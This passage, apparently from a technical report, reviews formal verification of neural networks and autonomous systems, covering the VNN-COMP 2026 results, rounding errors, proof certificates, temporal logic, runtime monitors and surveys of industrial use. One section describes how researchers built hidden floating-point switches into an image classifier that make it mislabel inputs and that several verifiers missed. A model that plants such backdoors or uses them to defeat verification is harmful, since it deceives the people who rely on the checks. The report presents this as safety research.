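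A runtime monitor can also check whether the vehicle still behaves as the model predicts. When Prebet and colleagues tried this, the simulator differed from their model so often that the check would have switched off the protection in most situations, so they relaxed the check to cover only the conditions most critical to safety. The check exposed the mismatch, but it could not make the original guarantee apply.

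Simulation also depends on a model, so the objection does not favour testing in a simulator over proof. The objection is also weaker against counterexamples. If a drone collides even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns, adding noise and pilot delay to the model would not excuse the failure, because the designers intended the networks to handle such simple encounters.

The objection still applies to a proof of safety, but how serious it is depends on which assumptions are in doubt. Braking distances follow from well-understood mechanics and measurable limits. But the highway proof also assumes a single lane and a starting state from which a crash is avoidable. If another car cuts in too closely, these assumptions fail and the proof no longer applies, even if every equation of motion is correct.

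## How large a network can be verified, and whether the verdict can be trusted

A verifier may run out of time on the network engineers want to use, or may report a false property as proved. Much of the evidence on both problems comes from the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner and colleagues give the results for 2026, when eleven teams entered thirteen tools.

### The 2026 competition

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost.

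The organisers group the instances into benchmarks. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants vote for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had the other six, with 245 instances. A year earlier, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks.

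In this table, a penalty means a wrong verdict or a missing or invalid counterexample in the regular track.

| Tool | Regular score (of 2,400) | Instances solved | Penalties | Extended score (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | 574.0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 478.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | – |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 271.3 |
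| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 158.0 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | 178.0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | – |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | – |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | – |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular instances and all of the extended ones. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of the regular instances, so nearly half of them need no advanced method.

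The next table groups the 30 benchmarks by type of property and gives the share that α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or counterexample. The organisers had no description of seven benchmarks, and the property is not clear from the names of four of these either.

| Kind of property | Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond robustness | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
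| | ACAS Xu, monotonic | – | 50 | 100% |
| | ACAS Xu, isomorphic | – | 50 | 100% |
| | Adaptive cruise control | – | 50 | 100% |
| | cersyve (safety certificates) | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| | LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| | LinearizeNN (taxiing aircraft) | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| | TLL (output limits) | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 100% |
| | NN4Sys (databases, video) | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 100% |
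| | ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 98.6% |
| | cGAN (generated images) | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 95.2% |
| Mixed | Collins RUL (component life) | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| | ReluSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 120 | 100% |
| Changes that preserve meaning | Distribution shift | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 100% |
| | safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| | MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 99.0% |
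| Pointwise robustness | VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| | YOLO (object detection) | – | 72 | 91.7% |
| | TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| | CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| | Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 80.0% |
| | Challenging certified training | – | 60 | 63.3% |
| | Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
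| Tests of the verifier | SAT ReLU | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| | SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 60 | 98.3% |
| Not described | MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| | CCTSDB-YOLO | 100,000 | 39 | 100% |
| | Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 6 | 100% |
| | Smart Turn | – | 50 | 100% |

Sixteen of the 30 benchmarks include properties beyond pointwise robustness, and eleven contain only such properties. However, the instances for power grids and generated images cover only small input regions. α,β-CROWN solved 802 of the 804 instances in those eleven benchmarks, but only 770 of the 975 instances in the eight benchmarks on pointwise robustness.

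This doesn't mean that broad requirements are easier to prove. Most of the networks in the eleven benchmarks have six inputs or fewer, so a verifier can split the input range directly, whereas a TinyImageNet picture has 9,408 inputs. Three image benchmarks also exclude images that a basic method could already verify. An instance also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample. On the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark, all 50 verdicts were counterexamples, and no tool proved any instance for the traffic-sign networks.

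### Size and difficulty

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for the two vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

The VGGNet-16 instances allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. If the allowed change is small enough that almost every ReLU stays on or stays off, the network is nearly linear across all the allowed inputs, however many weights it has. The transformers use attention, which is much harder to bound. Time limits averaged 20 minutes for VGGNet-16 and 100 seconds for the transformers.

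ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose the sum z entering a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is always on and outputs z, so a verifier never has to split it. A rewritten network could compute the same value as

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

Each of these two ReLUs may now be on or off, depending on z. On this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

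Networks trained to be provably robust can also take a long time to verify. For the certified-training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) ran out of time. Those checks alone took about 35 days of computing.

Because of timeouts, it can be impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. With a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved that one network was correct and robust on 66.04% of images and ran out of time on 6.58%. For a wider version of the network, the figures were 60.28% and 14.33%. The true share is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

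### Rounding and counterexamples

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common single-precision format, the next number after 2^24 (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. A computer that adds 1 to 2^24 therefore gets 2^24 again, and the order of a sum affects the result:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0

(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

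*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the first sum as an example. In double precision, which keeps more digits, the sum gives the correct answer of 1.

Rounding matters most when an output lies close to the limit in the property. Earlier competitions allowed for it by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, but this changed the property being checked. Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the property that f(x) stays below 1 for every x from 0 to 0.99995. The property is true, because f(x) = x on this range. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1 would count as a counterexample. One tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

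Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated range. The organisers run the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and check whether the output violates the property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't count against a tool that reported a proof. In the example, x = 1 is no longer allowed, but x = 0.99995 gives an output within 0.0001 of 1, so both tools would still score.

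Something like this probably happened in the cruise control benchmark. α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34 of the 50 instances, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for refuting 17. Since 34 and 17 total 51, at least one instance received opposite verdicts, and none of these tools lost points for it.

### Wrong verdicts

The correct answer to an instance is usually unknown, so a tool that wrongly reports "proved" loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Even if every error were caught, a tool that guessed "proved" would gain points on average as long as it was right more than 93.75% of the time.

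SobolBox samples a network, searches for its most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but they receive the same score as real proofs. On the cGAN benchmark, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, while no other tool had more than eight. It was penalised on two other instances.

ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances in the vision transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That benchmark excludes nearly all images with counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

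Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from 3-SAT formulas. Of its 100 formulas, 50 are known to have a solution and the other 50 have none. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. SuperSimple, which relies on such an attack, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one. On SAT ReLU, Agate received 42, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one. Ladner and colleagues do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so the number of false proofs is unclear. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a late bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples. The organisers plan to explore using the known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

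### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck came second in both tracks with no penalties. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it, mostly using Opus 4.8.

In the regular track, Vibecheck received credit for 1,947 proofs. The 3/n rule would put its rate of false proofs below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence, if the instances were a random sample and every false proof were detected. But the instances are not a random sample, and many come from earlier competitions, so the developers could check their tool's answers against known verdicts during development. Some false proofs may also have gone undetected because the other tools missed the counterexamples.

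Vibecheck's record is still better than that of several older tools, including NeuralSAT, so AI authorship alone is a poor reason to distrust a verifier. But if two people can produce a competitive verifier in two months, engineers may soon have to choose among many tools whose code few people have examined. In that case, a proof that someone else can check is better evidence for a verdict than the reputation of the tool or its developers.

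### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check. A proof that none exists can also be checked if it comes with a certificate recording its steps. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for the certificates that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*).

A certificate lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem and gives a set of multipliers for each. When the checker multiplies a case's constraints by these numbers and adds them up, it gets a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

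Reluplex can prove that y = f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays above −0.1 by splitting the second ReLU into two cases. A certificate for that proof has to rule out y ≤ −0.1 in both cases. If a and b are the outputs of the two ReLUs, y = a − b.

| Case | Known constraints | Sum of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Second ReLU off | b = 0 and a ≥ 0 | y = a, so y ≥ 0 |
| Second ReLU on | b = x − 1 and a ≥ x | y = (a − x) + 1, so y ≥ 1 |

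Both results contradict y ≤ −0.1. The checker only has to do these sums and confirm that the two cases cover every possibility. It can be much simpler than the verifier, which has to search for the split and the multipliers.

Marabou's original checker is an ordinary C++ program, which could itself contain bugs or rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another checker in Imandra, a language that supports exact arithmetic and lets programmers prove theorems about their programs. They proved that if this checker accepts a certificate, no counterexample to the stated constraints exists. They consider verifying a mature verifier directly to be nearly infeasible because such programs are so complex.

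The table gives average times per proof.

| Network | ReLUs | Certificates | Marabou finds the proof | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Steers a robot | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The verified checker took nearly five times as long to check the proofs as Marabou took to find them. Both networks are smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs, and the experiment left out certificates of 5 MB or more. The researchers also switched off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which larger networks need, because the checker's treatment of them is not yet proved correct. Marabou doesn't produce certificates for activation functions that are curved rather than piecewise linear.

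The theorem also takes the list of constraints as given, so the checker will not detect a mistake made by a program that translates the network or the requirement into constraints. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

Researchers can also define the network inside a theorem prover, which removes some of this translation. *TorchLean: Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes a framework that uses the same network definition for training, certificate checks and proofs. Users can choose the numerical precision and prove bounds on the rounding error. Size is a serious obstacle, however. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down can crash a theorem prover, because even networks considered small have tens of millions of parameters.

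### From the proof to the hardware

Even a correct certificate usually applies to the network as an exact formula, while the deployed program rounds its results. The rounding can also vary, because processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

In single precision, a unit that adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24 gets 512. If it starts with 2^24, adds the ones one at a time, and then adds −2^24, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues built sums of this kind into an MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.11%, as hidden switches that would make it mislabel images when the sum came out differently. The table shows the accuracy of one altered network in eight settings. PyTorch and Flux are software libraries for running networks.

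| Setting | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. All ten detected the switch in the table, because the range each calculated for the sum included the result that triggers it. But all ten missed a switch that responds to a change in precision, and another based on the sum of 512 ones. This last switch was never triggered in the eight settings, though another machine might add the numbers in the order that triggers it.

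Szász and colleagues prove that bounds calculated for one order of addition can exclude a result that another order produces, even if the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as careful verifiers do. Bounds are reliable if the hardware always uses the same order and the verifier follows it exactly, with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues did not build such a verifier, and they knew of none that is sound when the order can vary.

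These networks were sabotaged. In an honestly trained network, reordering the operations usually changes only the last few digits of the output, so a proof with a comfortable margin should still hold. But a company that buys a network from a supplier can't assume it was trained honestly, and Szász and colleagues cite other research in which reordering the operations was enough to create adversarial inputs.

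The file that stores the network can also be ambiguous. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard format, has no formal definition of its operations. Convolution is the basic operation of many image networks, but when they checked the ONNX documentation in 2024, a single sentence described what it computes. A verifier and a vehicle's software could therefore interpret the same file differently. A working group has started writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

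Carmakers have more control over these conditions than most users of machine learning. They can choose one processor and one software library for a vehicle, and have it process one image at a time in a fixed order. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, so that a verifier can bound the rounding error.

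## How mature formal methods are for whole autonomous systems

A neural network is only one part of an autonomous vehicle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design in which perception software turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, a planner chooses a route, a manoeuvre and an exact path, and a controller steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. Ordinary programs do much of this work, and engineers can apply formal methods to them that predate neural-network verification.

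Parts that work well separately can fail when combined. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle with a safety system that braked hard if the vehicle strayed from its path and came too close to an obstacle. To protect the steering gear, a controller limited the steering rate at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle could not steer sharply enough to follow its path, so it headed for the barrier and the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could stutter in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters rather than a basic flaw in the design.

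### Five tests of maturity

A formal method can be mature in one respect and not in another. This section uses five tests:

- Expressive specifications: engineers can write down the requirements they care about.
- Scale: the method works on systems of realistic size.
- Usable tools: engineers who are not specialists in proof can apply it.
- Repeated industrial use: companies rely on it in products, not just in demonstrations.
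- Acceptance by certifiers: the authorities that approve a system count the result as evidence.

F-16 fighter jets have operated since 2014 with an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but the system's requirement is narrow. Temporal logic can express much richer requirements, though much of the work applying it to robots consists of research case studies.

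### Writing a requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". The most common version, linear temporal logic, dates from 1977. It treats a system's behaviour as a sequence of steps and has four main operators (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

| Formula | Meaning |
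|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then |

Suppose a car has stopped at a pedestrian crossing. Two reasonable requirements are

G (pedestrian on crossing → car not on crossing)

F (car past crossing)

The "never together" requirement is a safety property (something bad never happens), and the "gets past" requirement is a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

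Without the brackets, the safety formula would usually mean that if a pedestrian is on the crossing for ever, the car is not on it now. Manganaris and colleagues omit the brackets from a similar rule for a robot that must stay out of a busy conference room.

To check the requirements, an engineer needs a model of the car and the pedestrian. In this model, the car is at the line, on the crossing or past it, and takes one step to clear the crossing. The pedestrian is away, waiting at the kerb or on the crossing, and at each step either stays put or moves to the next position, returning to "away" after crossing. Under the planner's cautious rule, the car drives on only if the pedestrian is away.

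| Car now | Pedestrian now | Car next | Pedestrian next |
|---|---|---|---|
| At line | Away | On crossing | Away or waiting |
| At line | Waiting | At line | Waiting or on crossing |
| At line | On crossing | At line | On crossing or away |
| On crossing | Away | Past | Away or waiting |
| On crossing | Waiting | Past | Waiting or on crossing |
| Past | Anywhere | Past | Stays or moves on |

A model checker explores such a model exhaustively. It starts with the car at the line and the pedestrian in any position, and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. It reaches every combination except the one with both the car and the pedestrian on the crossing, eight of the nine in all, so the safety requirement holds for runs of any length.

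A less cautious planner might let the car proceed unless somebody is already on the crossing. The model checker would find a one-step counterexample in which the car sets off at the same moment as the pedestrian at the kerb steps out.

The cautious planner fails the liveness requirement because the pedestrian can wait at the kerb forever, and the car will wait too. An engineer can add the assumption GF (pedestrian away), which means the pedestrian is away infinitely often. The car then always gets past, because the pedestrian will eventually be away while the car is at the line. A model checker cannot determine whether the assumption holds on a busy street.

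The safety proof also depends on the model's timing. If the car needed two steps to clear the crossing, a pedestrian who reached the kerb as the car set off could step out while it was still on the crossing.

Signal temporal logic, a later extension, adds measured quantities and time limits. It can express the requirement that the car's speed falls to zero within two seconds of a pedestrian stepping out. It also scores each run by the margin by which it meets or misses the requirement. If the gap to other cars must always be at least 2 m, a run whose smallest gap is 3.5 m scores 1.5, and a run whose smallest gap is 1.2 m scores −0.8.

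### Model checking a system's decisions

Real planners have far more states than this example. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that a naive planner for driving decisions can have fewer than five states, but handling the awkward cases may take at least three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each. Together these have over 8,000 combinations of states, which a model checker can explore easily but a person cannot. Ten machines of that size would have about ten trillion combinations. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on the size of system the method can check.

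Some systems make their high-level decisions with a rational agent, a program organised around beliefs, goals and intentions. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as it did. A car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. In a rational agent, these reasons are explicit in the program, so a model checker can examine them.

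*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018) lists a study that applied linear temporal logic and AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, to pilotless civilian aircraft. The study covered three scenarios: brake failure, an erratic intruder aircraft and low fuel. In the low-fuel scenario, a requirement might be that an agent that believes fuel is low eventually decides to land. Proving this would not show that the belief is correct, so an agent with a faulty fuel gauge could meet the requirement and still run out of fuel.

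### Proving theorems about controllers and traffic rules

A model checker of this kind needs a finite set of states. A theorem prover works with formulas, so one proof can cover every speed, distance or road width. A person usually supplies the main ideas, and the computer checks each step. The highway proof in differential dynamic logic described earlier is an example. Luckcuck and colleagues also list proofs about the navigation of a robotic ground vehicle and the control algorithms of surgical robots, both made with tools for versions of the same logic.

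Proof can also reveal that rules conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that one official driving handbook in Singapore suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. Suppose a car of width a is parked at the edge of a lane of width L beside such a line, and a car of width b wants to pass with a gap g. To stay in the lane, it needs

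a + g + b ≤ L

Since g must be at least 1 m, L must be at least a + b + 1. If both cars are 1.8 m wide, the lane must be at least 4.6 m wide. In a narrower lane, the moving car can obey both rules only by staying behind the parked one for ever, which breaks any requirement that it eventually reaches its destination.

This short proof holds for cars and lanes of every width. It shows the designers that somebody has to decide, before the car meets the situation on a road, which rule should give way, but it does not determine which rule that should be.

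A proof about a design does not automatically cover the code. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), by the same team as the longer survey, describes the "last link" between a formal model and a program as a limitation of work on robots. Closing this gap requires a formal translation between the two.

### Generating a planner from its requirements

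Synthesis avoids some of this problem by constructing the planner from the requirements. It treats the task as a game in which the planner chooses the car's moves and the environment chooses everything else. The planner must meet the requirements whatever the environment does. For the pedestrian crossing, the procedure is as follows:

1. Mark the state with both the car and the pedestrian on the crossing as unsafe.
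2. Forbid every move that could lead there. The car may not set off while the pedestrian is waiting or on the crossing.
3. If a state has no permitted moves left, mark it as unsafe too and repeat step 2. Here every state still has one, because the car can always wait at the line.
4. Build the planner from the remaining moves.

The tool produces the cautious rule without anyone writing it by hand. If the engineer also requires the car to get past the crossing, the tool reports that no planner can guarantee this, because the pedestrian may never leave. If the engineer then adds the assumption that the pedestrian is repeatedly absent, the tool returns the cautious rule.

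One study listed by Luckcuck and colleagues used two such tools, LTLMoP and TuLiP, to generate the behaviour of a driverless car in an urban environment.

A synthesised planner can meet a requirement in an unhelpful way. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station and can do so by never leaving. They recommend combining these requirements with an ordinary goal, such as a reward for collecting objects.

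Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, for all but the simplest requirements in linear temporal logic, no algorithm that learns a policy from them can guarantee near-optimal performance after a finite number of trials. Researchers therefore often train on relaxed requirements, so the trained policy still needs a separate check.

### Monitors with a simple fallback

Another approach leaves the complicated main controller unverified and checks its actions during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a monitor lets the main controller's action through if it is safe, and otherwise changes it or switches to a backup controller.

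Suppose x is the state of the system, u is the action that the main controller proposes, and F(x, u) is the state that would follow. Let S be a set of states in which the fallback can always keep the system. The switching version of the monitor then applies a simple rule:

If F(x, u) is in S, use u. Otherwise, use the fallback.

S must exclude some states in which no accident has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer avoid crashing. If the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, so S excludes any state in which a car at that speed has less than 40 m of room.

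If the system starts in S, it stays there, because the monitor permits only actions that keep it in S, and the fallback also keeps it there. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so the controller could be a neural network of any size or a person.

The system on the F-16 works on this principle, with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue is evidence for the design but not for formal proof, because a monitor can work without a proof that it is correct.

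*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a demonstration in which the aerospace company Collins applied the design to a neural network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will go and can switch from the network's route to one from a conventional backup planner. The tests included a moving storm and a network with deliberate defects.

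*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reports that the team generated the route-selection code from a formal specification, with a proof of correctness after each step. The team also used a solver to check a model of the monitor against its safety properties.

In separate work, Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned away, as expected. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which is the kind of mistake a monitor would have to catch.

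### Does a verified monitor replace verification of the network?

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that run time assurance keeps any unexpected behaviour by a network from affecting safety. If so, the limits on network verification would matter much less. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows and need not be repeated when the controller changes. This would help a company that often updates its software, since new weights invalidate earlier proofs about the network but not about the monitor.

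The main objection is that the monitor also needs the system's state as an input. The rule above assumes x is known, as most closed-loop proofs do. If the same perception network estimates x for both the controller and the monitor, one error can cause both to fail.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the monitor brakes when the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 40 m. If perception overestimates that distance by 10 m, the car is only 30 m away when it starts braking and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, even though the monitor followed its verified rule. If perception misses the obstacle altogether, the monitor does not brake.

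Newcomb and Ochoa describe a learning system with a safety guard that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Its developers proved the guard's underlying rules in differential dynamic logic, but the proof assumes that the guard receives the correct positions of dangerous objects. Those positions come from a learned detector, which the developers trained on a handful of labelled images.

Engineers can reduce the dependence by giving the monitor its own sensors. In the Collins demonstration, the position of the other aircraft came from its radio broadcasts, not from a camera network. This doesn't work for pedestrians, or for aircraft that aren't broadcasting. A car could use radar or lidar as a separate check, but separate sensors can still fail together, for example in heavy rain.

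Monitors can also detect signs that perception is unreliable. Newcomb and Ochoa describe one that records the activity of selected units in a network during training and gives a warning when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern. A warning guarantees that no training input was close to the new one. However, the basic version can produce many false alarms in use, and the lack of a warning does not show that the network's answer is right.

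In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) instead replaces the perception network in the analysis with a simple model of its possible errors. A model checker then derives the condition that the network's outputs must meet for the whole system to be safe, and a monitor checks the outputs against it. This gives engineers a specification for perception without requiring them to define every image. But a monitor that checks only the outputs can miss a plausible error. For example, a check for sudden jumps will not detect that a smoothly falling distance estimate is always 10 m too long.

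The fallback must also be safe. An F-16 can usually pull up into empty sky, but a car that brakes in an intersection may cause a different accident, as the vehicle with the steering limit showed. And if a network often outputs dangerous actions, the monitor will keep stopping the car, which may be safe but makes the car much less useful. Hobbs and colleagues say that monitors should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

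The argument from Collins is therefore convincing for a controller with trustworthy measurements and a fallback that is always available. For a car that relies on learned vision, a monitor can remove the need to prove that the network's driving decisions are safe, but perception still needs separate evidence.

### What the surveys measured

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues with a wider search. Two of its four authors had also led that earlier survey. The table compares both surveys with the review by Newcomb and Ochoa.

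| Survey | Subject | Years covered | Papers found | Papers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luckcuck and colleagues | Autonomous robots | 2007 to May 2018 | 156 | 63 |
| Azaiez and colleagues | Autonomous robots | 2007 to 2024 | 20,764 | 181 |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Safety-critical machine learning | 2020 to June 2025 | 916 | 46 |

The survey by Manganaris and colleagues covers learned robot controllers and organises the field by method instead of counting papers.

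Model checking was the most common method in both surveys of robots. Azaiez and colleagues found it in 130 of their 181 papers, or 72%. Runtime verification appeared in 24, theorem proving in 18, plan synthesis in 17 and controller synthesis in 15, and a paper could use more than one method. Luckcuck and colleagues suggested that model checking is popular because it is easy to explain to people with no experience of formal methods, whereas theorem provers require expert knowledge.

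The later survey found a marked increase in runtime verification from 2013 onwards. In that survey, 17% of papers combined different formal methods, compared with 13% in the earlier survey. In 31 papers, researchers applied formal methods to a system with at least one learned component. This work has increased since 2018, but even in 2024 there were at most six such papers.

These changes are less certain than they appear from the counts. Azaiez and colleagues warn that the different search methods make comparison difficult. Their survey also includes the years covered by the original, so its totals don't describe only the years since. They searched for model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification by name, which may have made these methods look more common relative to others.

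Paper counts also measure research activity, not industrial use. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* reported that robot developers resisted formal methods, which they saw as a complicated extra step, and that suitable tools were lacking. Models could often be used in only one tool. Newcomb and Ochoa found similar problems in 2026. The methods they reviewed required a lot of technical expertise, and the papers rarely discussed how to use them with mainstream machine-learning software.

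Their review also found that most experiments used small or medium-sized networks and narrow benchmarks, without real-world validation. Only seven of the 46 papers explicitly discussed their limitations. However, the review left out papers about autonomous systems in general, so it is weak evidence about the planners and monitors around a network.

Manganaris and colleagues describe a similar problem of scale. The best robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and many verifiers cannot handle either. Specification languages have also become more expressive. Some can describe random events, and others can describe systems that cannot observe everything around them. Manganaris and colleagues found none that handles both, although a car in traffic constantly faces both. They expect researchers to give up some of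 the strongest guarantees for methods that work on larger systems.

Direct evidence about industrial practice is older. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a mid-2019 survey of practitioners, who specified requirements for autonomous components in ordinary language more than twice as often as in any formal notation. Automated analysis of models was the least common way of checking these components, at 3%, compared with 20% for testing in simulation. Only 34 people answered that question, and machine learning accounted for 12% of the methods used to build the components, so the figures may not describe current practice.

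Only 24% of the systems in that survey had gone through any certification. According to Fisher and colleagues, one obstacle to using formal methods more in certification was that, in 2020, the written standards could not be turned into formal specifications that a tool could check.

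## Vulnerabilities in the software around the model

Planners, monitors and neural networks all run as ordinary software, and a bug in that software can defeat a proof about any of them. A claim that a system is free of vulnerabilities therefore combines two claims that people easily confuse:

- No input can mislead the model.
- The code that trains and runs the model has no flaws that an attacker could exploit.

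Suppose a car's software reads images from files and passes them to a neural network. One attacker changes a few pixels so that the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The file is valid, and the software works as its programmers intended. Another attacker writes a file that declares a width of 100 pixels but contains rows of 10,000. If the software reserves memory for 100 pixels and copies in all 10,000, the excess overwrites adjacent memory. This fault, a buffer overflow, can change the network's weights or let the attacker take control of the software.

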